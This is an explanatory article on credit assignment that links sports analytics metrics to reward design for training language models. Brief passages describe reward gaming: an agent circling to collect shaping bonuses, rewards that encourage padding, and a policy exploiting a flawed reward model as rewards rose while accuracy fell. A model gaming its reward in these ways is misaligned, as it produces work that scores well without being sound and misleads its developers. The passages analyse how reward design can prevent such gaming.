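# Crediting single actions: lessons from sports analytics for language model rewards

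## What is the credit problem in sports and in language models?

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing a result among the actions that led to it. Sports analysts face it when they estimate how much a single play contributed to a win. Developers of large language models face it when they train a model on whether its answers are right, because a long answer contains thousands of small choices but gets only one grade at the end.

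In a hypothetical baseball game, the home team wins 3–2. The score is tied in the last inning when the first batter walks. The second bunts and is out, but the runner moves to second base. The third strikes out. The fourth hits a soft fly ball that drops between two fielders, and the runner scores. Most reports will credit the fourth batter. But the first batter scored the run after walking, the score was tied only because the home team had scored twice earlier, and its pitchers had held the visitors to two runs over nine innings. The bunt is even harder to judge because it both helped and hurt the team's chances.

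Suppose a language model is asked for the diagonal of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 21. It answers in five steps: it restates the problem, notes that the length and width add up to 10 and multiply to 21, observes that the diagonal squared must equal the square of the sum minus twice the product, calculates 100 − 42 = 58, and correctly answers √58. The third step looks like the one that earned the result, though without that shortcut the model might have found the sides (7 and 3) and reached √58 by Pythagoras's theorem anyway. In that case, the shortcut changed little. The credit a step deserves depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed.

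*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem back to 1961. Its explanation of why the problem is hard fits the fly ball well. Feedback is late and noisy and reveals little about causes, so a lucky outcome looks much like a good decision.

### States, actions and values

Both examples use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A *state* is the situation before an action. Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* that the simplest useful state in baseball combines which bases have runners (eight arrangements) with the number of outs (none, one or two), which makes 24 states. For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written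 so far. An *action* for the model is the next token (a word or a piece of one) or, if actions are defined as larger units, the next step of the solution.

Some models also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many turns. In this setting, an action is usually a whole turn, and the state includes files and web pages that the model observes only in part.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

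The *state value* is the expected result from a given state, and it depends on which result one counts. George Lindsey estimated such values for baseball from games played in 1959 and 1960, and Baumer and colleagues reproduce his table. Teams with a runner on first and nobody out scored 0.813 runs on average in the rest of the inning, while teams with a runner on second and one out scored 0.671. A bunt that moves a team from the first state to the second therefore looks like a mistake if one counts average runs. But a team that is tied in the last inning needs only one run, and in the same table the bunt barely changes the chance of scoring at least once, from 39.6% to 39.0%.

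Nobody could draw up a table like Lindsey's for a language model, because almost every state is new. Developers can instead estimate a state's value by having the model continue a half-finished answer several times. Each sampled continuation is a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that end in the right answer is the estimate. Suppose that five of eight rollouts reach √58 from the end of the second step, and all eight do from the end of the third. The estimated value rises from 0.625 to 1, and the increase of 0.375 estimates the *advantage* of the third step, which is how much better it was than what the policy does on average from the same state. The estimated value stays at 1 through the last two steps, so their estimated advantage is zero.

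In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) show an answer with a single critical step, after which every continuation succeeds. They also measured advantages on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

### How training turns a reward into credit

An *outcome reward* is a single reward at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A *dense reward* goes to many steps along the way. In either case training works by sampling answers and then changing the model's parameters so that good actions become more likely. The usual rule, the policy gradient, is

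gradient = average over sampled answers of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token aₜ in state sₜ. The ∇ log π term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely, and the advantage A sets how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. If A is positive, the token becomes more likely in that state, and if A is negative, less likely.

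Nobody knows the true advantages. An old method called REINFORCE credits every token with the final result minus a baseline, such as the average result. Subtracting the baseline makes single updates less noisy without changing their average direction. A later method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gives each token its own credit by training a second network, the critic, to predict the state value at each token. This takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward.

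*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the groups are large because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question.

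Suppose the model answers the rectangle problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so every token of the two correct answers gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token of the six wrong ones gets −0.25. (Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, changes these to 1.73 and −0.58.) Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general form without the division: if k of R answers are correct, the correct ones get 1 − k/R and the others get −k/R. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

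Mishra and colleagues also state the uniform credit as a theorem, though it follows almost immediately from how the method works. *FIPO* (2026) describes it as a matter of design. In the rectangle solution, the restatement of the problem gets the same credit as the shortcut.

Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, which is a bit strong. The model also restates the problem in its wrong answers, where the restatement gets −0.25. Over many samples the positive and negative credits roughly cancel, and net credit goes to whatever appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. The derivation by Mishra and colleagues, in which GRPO is REINFORCE with a particular baseline, implies this too. Uniform credit is about right on average but very noisy in any one answer. This may be part of why such simple methods often do well, which Kazemnejad and colleagues treat as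 a puzzle.

How much the noise hurts depends on the length of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths. A model uses about 500 tokens on a school-level word problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more on a hard competition mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged about 23,000 per problem on one such exam. A baseball game has about 300 pitches, so giving one reward for 23,000 tokens is like reporting one win or loss for every 75 games' worth of pitches. The comparison is loose, because many tokens involve almost no choice.

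The credit problem is worse for agents, whose runs last from 10 to over 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one setup on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the run fails, dozens of good later actions receive the same penalty. Zhang thinks uniform credit works tolerably for single answers, where few decisions are critical. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times lower in a run of 100 turns, though this is a rough figure based on a scaling argument.

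### Where step scores come from

The obvious remedy is to score each step of a solution or run, which developers usually do by training a *process reward model*. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO that uses these scores, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and the steps after it. Training a process reward model requires examples of scored steps, which come from three sources.

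People can write the step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labellers marked the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, with a neutral label for ambiguous steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Collecting labels cost too much for the researchers to test their collection choices at full scale. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels in general as accurate but hard to scale.

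Rollouts can replace human labellers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They let a second model, the completer, finish the solution eight times from each step. A "hard" label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, while a "soft" label is the share that succeed, so the second step of the rectangle solution would get a hard label of 1 or a soft label of 0.625. They labelled around 440,000 solutions this way without human marking. The label depends on the completer as well as the step, because a strong completer can recover from a bad step, making it look fine, and a weak one can fail after a sound step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also finds that such labels are noisy and highly sensitive to the sampling model.

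The remaining option is to ask a strong language model to judge each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on all three kinds of label. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, the one trained on a judge's labels 46.5, and the one trained on rollouts 40.1. The judge and rollout scores can be compared directly because both sets of labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, and fewer than a third as many, which makes their lead more impressive but also harder to interpret. The team then kept only the solutions on which the judge and rollouts agreed about where the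 error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting model still roughly matched the one trained on the judge's labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than a judge's or a person's, and that filtering by consensus helps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in what the labels mean, which seems right. A person or a judge assesses whether a step is *correct*, while rollouts estimate whether the solution will *succeed* from there. These can easily differ, and neither measures the step's contribution. A human labeller passes a step that restates the problem because it is correct, although it achieves nothing. The arithmetic after the shortcut gets a perfect rollout score, although success was already certain. Isolating the shortcut requires subtracting the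 value before a step from the value after it.

The 2026 survey of credit assignment holds that process reward models simply are a form of credit assignment. That fits a model trained on rollouts, once someone does the subtraction. It fits a correctness checker less well. (Whether step scores of either kind produce better models than outcome rewards do is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

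### Awards, hiring and training

The right kind of score depends on its use. In *Meta-Analytics*, a paper on how to evaluate sports statistics, Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016) distinguish between attribution, which means crediting a player with part of a team's success, and acquisition, which means deciding whether to sign or keep a player. When a jury uses attribution to decide an end-of-year award, it does not matter whether the player could repeat the performance or even, arguably, how much of it was luck. Chance and teammates' help are therefore part of the signal. They are noise to a club deciding whether to sign a player, because its central question is whether the player can repeat the performance.

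A jury can fairly count the soft fly ball because it won the game. But a club thinking of signing the batter should give it almost no weight, because a fielder would catch the same ball on another night.

Rewarding a language model is a third use, which Franks and colleagues do not discuss. The reward makes the policy more likely to take the same action in similar states. The nearest equivalent in baseball is a coach deciding whether to tell the batter to swing at that pitch again. Luck is noise for both the coach and the club. The club also wants to strip out circumstances, to see what the player would do on a different team, but the coach needs them because the lesson is about what to do in the same situation. Training also changes the policy being measured, whereas an award for last season cannot change how anyone played that season. The policy drifts towards whatever scored well, including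 actions scored too highly by mistake. As it changes, its old state values go out of date, because they were averages over what the old policy would have done next.

So the three uses call for different metrics. For awards, one can add up how much each play changed the team's chance of winning (win probability added), including the effects of luck and timing. A club needs a statistic that distinguishes between players and is stable for each player from season to season. Training on outcomes requires the advantage of an action in its state, which is how much better or worse the expected outcome is after that action than the average expected from that state.

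Even the advantage can reward flawed reasoning. Suppose a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer. This is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues report that models regularly reach correct answers through flawed steps. GRPO with an outcome reward gives both errors the same positive credit as every other token in the response. Credit estimated from rollouts would penalize the first error, because few continuations recover from it, and strongly reward the second, because it led back to the right answer. This credit is appropriate if the developer only wants right answers to questions like this one, but if the developer wants sound reasoning, someone has to check the steps themselves, and would mark both wrong.

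## How does a final result become values for single plays?

Analysts in most sports use the same recipe. They estimate the value of every state a game can be in, then credit a play with the value after it minus the value before it, plus anything the team scored on the play itself:

credit = r + V(after) − V(before)

Powers (2024) gives the recipe in this form in the lecture notes *Player Evaluation and In-Game Strategy*, and adds that it tends to work well in baseball and American football and less well in basketball and soccer, which have less structure. Almost all of the difficulty lies in estimating V, since crediting a play then takes one subtraction.

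### Runs and wins in baseball

Analysts call Lindsey's table of average runs a *run expectancy* table. The table is enough to assign a value to each play in the last inning of the hypothetical 3–2 game, which ended when the soft fly ball dropped for a single.

Lindsey's figures for scoring at least once also give a rough chance of winning. The home team wins if it scores; otherwise the game goes to extra innings, treated here as a coin toss.

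| Play | Expected runs | Credit in runs | Chance of winning | Credit in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.461 → 0.813 | +0.352 | 0.627 → 0.698 | +0.071 |
| Bunt | 0.813 → 0.671 | −0.142 | 0.698 → 0.695 | −0.003 |
| Strikeout | 0.671 → 0.297 | −0.374 | 0.695 → 0.606 | −0.089 |
| Single | 0.297 → 0, plus 1 run | +0.703 | 0.606 → 1 | +0.394 |

The fourth batter gets the most credit in both runs and wins. But the walk is worth half as much as the single in runs, and less than a fifth as much in wins. The coin toss is crude, but the last figure agrees with a published one. According to The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*, a single that scores a runner from second with two out in the bottom of the ninth of a tied game is worth 0.39 wins, while the same hit in the bottom of the first is worth 0.09.

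The last column is *win probability added*. If a single lifts the batting team's chance of winning from 71% to 87%, the batter gets +0.16 and the defence gets −0.16. Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* explains how the site assigns this credit in its database of 9 million plays. The site assigns the defence's whole loss to the pitcher, though it acknowledges that fielders and baserunners surely deserve some of the credit or blame. The site assumes average teams when it calculates these values, so a player whose credits add up to zero is average.

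Baseball Reference values one example play in both runs and wins. The home team is two runs down in the third inning, with one out and runners on first and third, and can expect to score 1.186 more runs. A triple scores both runners and leaves the team expecting 0.942 more, so the batter is credited with 2 + 0.942 − 1.186, or about 1.76 runs. The triple also raises the team's chance of winning from 40% to 61%, so it is worth 0.21 wins.

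Baumer and colleagues trace win probability in baseball to another paper by Lindsey, from 1961. In 1970 Mills and Mills used it to rate players. They added up each player's positive and negative changes in win probability separately and reported the positive share of the total.

### Football and soccer

In American football, the state includes the position of the ball, the down (which of its four attempts the team is on) and the distance the team still needs for a new set of attempts. Carter and Machol made the first estimates of state values in 1971, for first downs only. They averaged the value of the next score by either team, counting the opponent's scores as negative, so a state can have a negative value. In their table, which Baumer and colleagues reproduce, a first down 95 yards from the opponent's goal line is worth −1.245 points, and one 5 yards away is worth 6.041.

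*Expected points added* is the change in this value. Suppose a team completes a 20-yard pass that takes it from a first down 75 yards out (0.236) to a first down 55 yards out (1.538). The pass adds 1.302 expected points, though nobody has scored. Later models also use the down, the yards needed for a new first down and the time left. Yurko and colleagues, for instance, predicted the probability of each kind of next score and multiplied it by the points that score is worth. Powers notes that it is less clear in football than in baseball which players should get the credit, because many players take part in every play.

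Soccer has few goals and few natural stops. *Expected threat* copes by dividing the pitch into a grid of zones and asking how likely a team with the ball in each zone is to score before losing it. The value of a zone z is

xT(z) = P(shoot) · P(goal if shot) + P(move) · Σ T(z → z′) · xT(z′)

where T(z → z′) is the share of attempted moves from z that successfully reach z′. Zone values appear on both sides, so the analyst starts with zeros everywhere and updates the grid until the numbers settle. A pass from a zone worth 0.02 to one worth 0.10 earns 0.08. The simple version leaves out where the defenders are, and it treats losing the ball as worth zero even in front of one's own goal.

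Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, added the danger of conceding. Their method, VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities), gives action aᵢ, which moves the game from state Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ, the value

V(aᵢ) = [P_scores(Sᵢ) − P_scores(Sᵢ₋₁)] − [P_concedes(Sᵢ) − P_concedes(Sᵢ₋₁)]

Both probabilities are for the acting player's team and cover only the next ten actions. If a risky pass raises the chance of scoring from 0.03 to 0.08 and the chance of conceding from 0.01 to 0.02, its value is 0.04.

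To get the probabilities, Decroos and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for scoring and one for conceding. The training label for a state is 1 if the team scores (or, for the second classifier, concedes) within the next ten actions, and 0 otherwise. The classifiers' only inputs are the last three actions (type, outcome, body part, location, speed of play) and the score. Decroos and colleagues applied the method to 11,565 league games from seven national top divisions and rated each player by the sum of his action values per 90 minutes. They could not check these ratings directly, because nobody knows the true values of the actions.

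VAEP did badly when other researchers tried it on ice hockey, where its ratings of forwards had a correlation of only 0.24 with points (goals plus assists). The researchers blamed the small number of positive labels, which led their classifier to give nearly every action a similar value. They also had to build their own version because they could not get the original code to handle their data, so the result may be weak evidence against the original VAEP.

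### Why the credits add up

In a game or solution with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and a reward only at the end, the credits are

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})]

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the sum reduces to V(s_T) − V(s₀). At the end nothing remains to be estimated, so V(s_T) is the result R. The credits therefore add up to R − V(s₀), the result minus the result expected at the start. In the baseball inning, they add up to 1 − 0.627 = 0.373 wins. The run credits, including the run itself, add up to 1 − 0.461 = 0.539 runs.

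Failures are credited the same way. Baumer and colleagues show a basketball possession from 2013 that began with an expected value of about 1.0 points for Miami. That value had risen to 1.276 when Mario Chalmers released a three-point shot and missed. The build-up gets +0.276 and the miss gets −1.276, for a total of −1.0.

VAEP's credits also cancel when summed, but the final term that remains is a forecast for the next ten actions instead of the match result, so the credits need not add up to the score.

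The same arithmetic applies to a language model's solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in five steps, and its chance of reaching the right answer starts at 0.40 and moves to 0.45, 0.40, 0.80, 0.75 and 1 after each step in turn.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Own credit | Own and all later credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.55 |
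| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The five credits sum to 0.60, which is 1 − 0.40. A developer who instead added up the raw values after each step would get 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.40.

Suppose the model writes its third step as two shorter ones, with a value of 0.60 in between. The raw sum rises to 4.00, although the reasoning is the same. The total credit stays at 0.60, because the two halves get 0.20 each where the whole step got 0.40. A step that changes nothing gets zero credit, but it adds the full value of the resulting state to the raw sum, so rewarding the raw sum would encourage padding.

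Averaging makes the score depend on the number of steps again. Powers rates a player by the average credit per play, which makes sense when the rules define a play. But a language model sets where its own steps begin and end, and in this example, splitting the third step lowers the average from 0.12 to 0.10.

### Which extra rewards leave the goal unchanged?

Differences in value have another property that matters for training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, took a task that already has a reward and asked what one can add to it without changing which policies are best. Their answer is any extra reward of the form

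F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. The discount factor γ is the rate at which the task shrinks rewards for each step of delay, and γ = 1 means no shrinking. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. With γ = 1 and Φ = V, it gives the credits from sports.

Over a whole run, the discounted extras again telescope, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero at the end. Every policy starts from the same s₀ and loses the same amount, so the extras don't change how the policies rank. This holds even if V is inaccurate, although a poor potential may slow learning.

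Extra rewards that lack the potential form can change which policy is best. A program that earns a bonus for every move towards a goal, and loses nothing for moving away, may earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs of this sort to such rewards, and show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

The conditions are easy to break by accident:

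- The extra reward has to use the task's own γ.
- The potential may depend on the state but not on which action the agent chose there.
- In a task without discounting, the potential must be zero at every ending, or at least the same at all of them. Otherwise the agent collects a bonus for stopping in one place and not another. (The lecture notes *Inverse RL* handle this by treating the final state separately when γ = 1.)

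Win probability added can set V to 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, despite the last condition, because it gives no separate reward for the result. Giving R at the end and setting the final potential to zero produces the same total. Giving R while also keeping a model's estimate as the final potential would count the result twice, the second time only as an estimate.

The original theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed. Repeatedly retraining a value model breaks that assumption, but Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.

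Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. No other form of extra reward is safe for someone who knows nothing about how a task's states follow one another, because any other form makes a worse policy look best in some task. Other forms can be safe for a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in each case.

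### One step's credit or everything after it?

The theorem implies that, in many training methods, dense rewards made from differences in value only add a baseline to the outcome reward. These methods credit an action with its own reward plus all later rewards. From state s onwards, the rewards sum to R − V(s), the outcome reward minus the baseline V(s), as the last column of the five-step example shows.

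That contribution has some value, but R − V(s) credits individual steps within a solution imprecisely. Step 2 lowered the chance of success and still gets +0.55 because the solution eventually worked. Using only the change in V from before the step to after it gives −0.05.

Both ways of crediting are right on average if V is right. The third step, for example, raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80, so its own difference is always +0.40. The other credit depends on how the solution ends. It is 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 in 80% of continuations and 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 in the other 20%. The average is again +0.40, but with a standard deviation of 0.40 that comes entirely from what happens after the step, which is a lot in a long solution or an agent's run.

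Suppose, though, that the value model is wrong, and the true chance after the third step is 0.60. The step's own difference is still +0.40 every time, twice the correct credit, and sampling more solutions won't fix the error. R − V(s) now averages 0.6 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.40 = +0.20, which is correct. An error in V(s), the value before the step, does less harm to R − V(s) because it shifts the credit of every possible action in that state by the same amount and cancels out of the average update. So the choice is between noise from later steps and errors in V. Most PPO implementations blend the two methods, giving less weight to differences further ahead.

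Language models have one advantage over baseball here. The batter's own difference includes the luck of the play. For this reason Powers judges a manager's decision by the average value of all the states it could lead to. When a language model adds a step to its solution, only one state can follow, namely the old text plus the new step. If V is right, the difference in value is exactly the advantage. (For agents the luck returns, because a web page or a test run may come back with anything.)

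### Reinforcement learning in hockey

Some sports researchers already estimate V with reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 3.4 million events from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. The network estimates an *action value*, Q(s, a), the expected result given the state and the player's action. Here the result is the next goal, so for each event the network estimates the probabilities that the home team scores next, that the away team does, and that neither scores before the game ends.

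The network predicts the next goal rather than the final result because a player whose team leads by two with a minute left can hardly affect who wins, but his coach still wants him to play well. For each estimate, it uses up to ten events, going back no further than the last change of possession. Training reduces the gap between each estimate and the estimate for the following event, plus any goal. The network therefore learns from every pass and block, including the many that are not soon followed by a goal.

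An action's *impact* is the change in Q from the previous event to this one, and a player's Goal Impact Metric is the sum of his impacts over the season. Taylor Hall came first with 96.4, although several players in the top 20 scored more than his 26 goals. Liu and Schulte attribute his rank partly to his exceptional number of passes.

Liu's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Action-Value Functions for Evaluating Players in Professional Team Sports* (2020), has fuller results. Of the metrics compared, this one had the highest correlation with 12 of 14 standard season statistics, including 0.93 with points. It also correlated with the size of the contracts players signed for the next two seasons, at 0.67 and 0.76. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the metric is a total and good players get more ice time, with which it has a correlation of 0.84. Liu chose not to divide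 by playing time, arguing that doing so would penalize strong players, but that makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from valuing single actions well.

Liu also proves that, under a suitable definition of impact, a player's total equals the amount by which he beats an average player acting in the same situations (a particular choice of baseline). Liu therefore interprets the total divided by 82 games as expected goals added per game. By this measure, Hall would have added almost 1.2 goals per game more than an average player, in a season when he had 65 goals and assists in total. Values that large are hard to believe, though the ranking of players may still be useful.

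Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, thought that goals were too rare a reward to learn from. They found that Q-values learned from goals vary little between situations and favour players close to the goal. All but one of the top 50 players on the Goal Impact Metric were forwards. They therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They assumed that professionals mostly know what they are doing, inferred which situations the players were trying to reach, and kept the inferred reward close to one that rewards goals. They did this for one team at a time, treating the opponent as part of the environment.

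On data from 2018–19, 32 of the resulting top 50 players were defencemen. For forwards, the correlation with assists rose from 0.76 for the Goal Impact Metric to 0.88, and the correlation with points rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Luo and colleagues also report that their Q-values have a standard deviation of 1.22, compared with 0.10 for Q-values learned from goals. This is weak evidence because the average of their Q-values is also about twelve times as high.

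This learned reward is dense, but it need not have the potential form. It rewards teams for being in positions that professional teams prefer. That seems fine for ranking players, but as a training reward it could change which play is best, and a team might learn to reach good positions and stay there. This risk doesn't arise in either hockey project, because both only describe how people already play.

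### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, took the shaping formula into language model training. They call their method Conditional Reward Modeling. Its process reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to put the solution beyond rescue, given that all earlier steps were fine. The chance that the solution is still sound after step t is then

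S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

They use log S(t) as the potential. The reward for each step is the change in potential, log(1 − h(t)). If three steps have h = 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the rewards are −0.105, −0.223 and 0. They add up to −0.329, which is the logarithm of 0.72, and 0.72 is the estimated chance that the answer is right.

Unlike a chance of winning, S(t) can only fall. In the five-step example, the third step doubled the chance of success. Under Conditional Reward Modeling, the most a step can get is zero, when it is certain not to ruin anything, so the scheme penalizes mistakes but can't reward a breakthrough. On the other hand, extra steps can't raise the total.

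The rewards are also tied less closely to the outcome than the appeal to Ng and colleagues suggests. Zhang, Shan and colleagues train the reward model on solutions labelled right or wrong, with the first wrong step marked, so its estimates do reflect outcomes. But in their main experiment, the language model then trains without any check of its final answers. Its rewards add up to log S(T), which is based on the reward model's estimate for the finished solution. The theorem guarantees that added rewards won't distort a true reward, but this training has no true reward. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, training will favour that kind of answer.

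Conditional Reward Modeling still performed well in tests that compared several step rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without answer checks. The model trained with it solved 77.8% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 76.0% for PURE, the best rival method, and 71.6% for an ordinary process reward model. With the ordinary reward model, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the answers became repetitive.

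The most striking result was a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, a competition exam, against PURE's 26.6%. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is five problems. With an added reward for correct final answers, the score on this exam dropped to 33.3%, while scores on the other five tests rose. The drop looks more like chance than a harmful effect of checking answers.

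## What should an action be compared with?

When we subtract the value before a play from the value after it, we compare the play with what usually happens in that situation. Other comparisons give the same play different credit.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) uses one of them in *Leverage Score*, a statistic it developed with Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. In AWS's example, a made shot raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Win probability added would credit the shot with 10 percentage points. But if the shot had missed, the other team would have had the ball and the chance would have been 48%. Leverage Score credits the shot with the difference between 60% and 48%, which is 12 points, and divides that credit among all ten players on the court.

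The 48% is an estimate for a miss that didn't happen. It comes from a model, trained on about 3,700 games, that estimates the chance of winning from the score, the time left and a few other features. The 50% and 60% are also estimates, but for situations that did occur.

The 50% already accounts for the possibility that the shot goes in. If it describes the moment of the shot, it must be a weighted average of 60% and 48%, which implies a one-in-six chance of making the shot. Compared with the 50%, a make earns +10 and a miss −2, which average out to zero over many such shots. Compared with the opposite result, a make earns +12, and a miss would earn −12 if the system treated misses the same way. The average would then be −8 per attempt, even though taking the shot did the team no harm. The 12 points show how much depended on the shot, which interests fans, but they are a poor guide to whether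 the player should shoot.

Even the 10 points are the wrong number for that, because a player can choose to shoot or, say, pass, but can't choose to make the shot. If a pass would have left the team with a 53% chance, then shooting was three points worse on average, even if the shot went in. Training a policy requires this last comparison, between available actions, because a policy also chooses its actions and not their results.

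### Average and replacement-level baselines

Comparing a player with the average works well for single plays but can mislead over a season. A batter who is exactly average for 600 plate appearances totals 0 runs above average, while one who is 5 runs better than average over 150 plate appearances totals 5. But a club that loses the first batter has to fill 600 plate appearances, and it usually can't find an average player for free.

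*Wins above replacement* (WAR) therefore compares players with a *replacement-level* player, someone a club could sign at almost any time for very little. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, assumes such a player produces 17.5 fewer runs than an average one over 600 plate appearances. The first batter is 17.5 runs above replacement, and the second is about 9.4 (5 plus a quarter of 17.5). Ten runs are worth roughly one win, so the first batter is worth about 1.75 wins and the second about 0.9.

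The average is the better baseline for judging how well someone played, but replacement level is better for estimating what a club would lose without him. Bill James, who used replacement level in the early 1980s, argued that nothing much happens to a player who falls slightly below average, whereas one who falls below replacement level loses his job.

In language model training, the advantage compares an action with the policy's own average. Replacement level would be a bad baseline here because it would give every ordinary step a small positive reward. In baseball, it is reasonable to give an average player credit for every plate appearance, since a manager decides how often he bats. But a language model controls how many steps it writes, so the reward would encourage padding.

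The choice of baseline can also change which actions in a run get credit. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) calculated credits for a 13-step run through a small grid world, in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline was random actions, nearly every step got similar credit, because a mistake anywhere would probably have ruined the run. When the baseline was a navigator that always takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong.

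### Credit as an experiment

Zhang's 2026 survey builds the choice of comparison into the definition of credit. In slightly simplified notation, the credit for an action a is

Δ = E[ R(run with a) − R(run with a′) ], from the same state, with a′ drawn from q, under ρ

Here R is the final reward, q is the declared source of alternative actions, and ρ stands for everything that happens after the action: which policy continues, for how long, how a checker grades the result, and how chance enters. Changing q or ρ changes the quantity being measured. If q is the policy itself and the same policy continues, Δ is the ordinary advantage.

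In the rectangle problem, every continuation succeeded after the shortcut, and its credit compared with the policy's average step was 0.375. Suppose we instead compare the shortcut with solving for the two sides, and seven of eight continuations succeed from there. The shortcut's credit is then only 0.125, and both values are correct because they use different comparisons.

Zhang shows that one can measure Δ by restoring exactly the same state, trying a in one branch and a′ in the other, letting both continue under ρ, and averaging the difference in reward over many repetitions. This average is an unbiased estimate of Δ because the procedure is a controlled experiment that matches Δ's definition. Using the same random numbers in both branches can make the estimate less noisy, but it doesn't change what the experiment measures.

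Logs of past games or runs are much weaker evidence, even when the recorded states match. In baseball, managers ask weak hitters to bunt more often than strong ones, and Lindsey's 24 states don't include the batter. So if teams with a runner on first and nobody out score less after bunts than after ordinary swings, weaker hitters may explain some of the difference. Logs can identify the effect of an action only if, among cases with the same recorded state, both actions sometimes occur and the choice between them is unrelated to how well each would have worked.

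Zhang's second result is an example in which the logs aren't enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. The survey states it abstractly, but a concrete version could involve an agent that can fetch a file with tool A or tool B. A server is in mode A half the time and mode B the other half. The agent sees a status message and always uses the matching tool, so every run succeeds, but the log omits the message.

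| Server mode | Tool used | Result | Other tool, first world | Other tool, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Success | B would fail | B would succeed |
| B | B | Success | A would succeed | A would fail |

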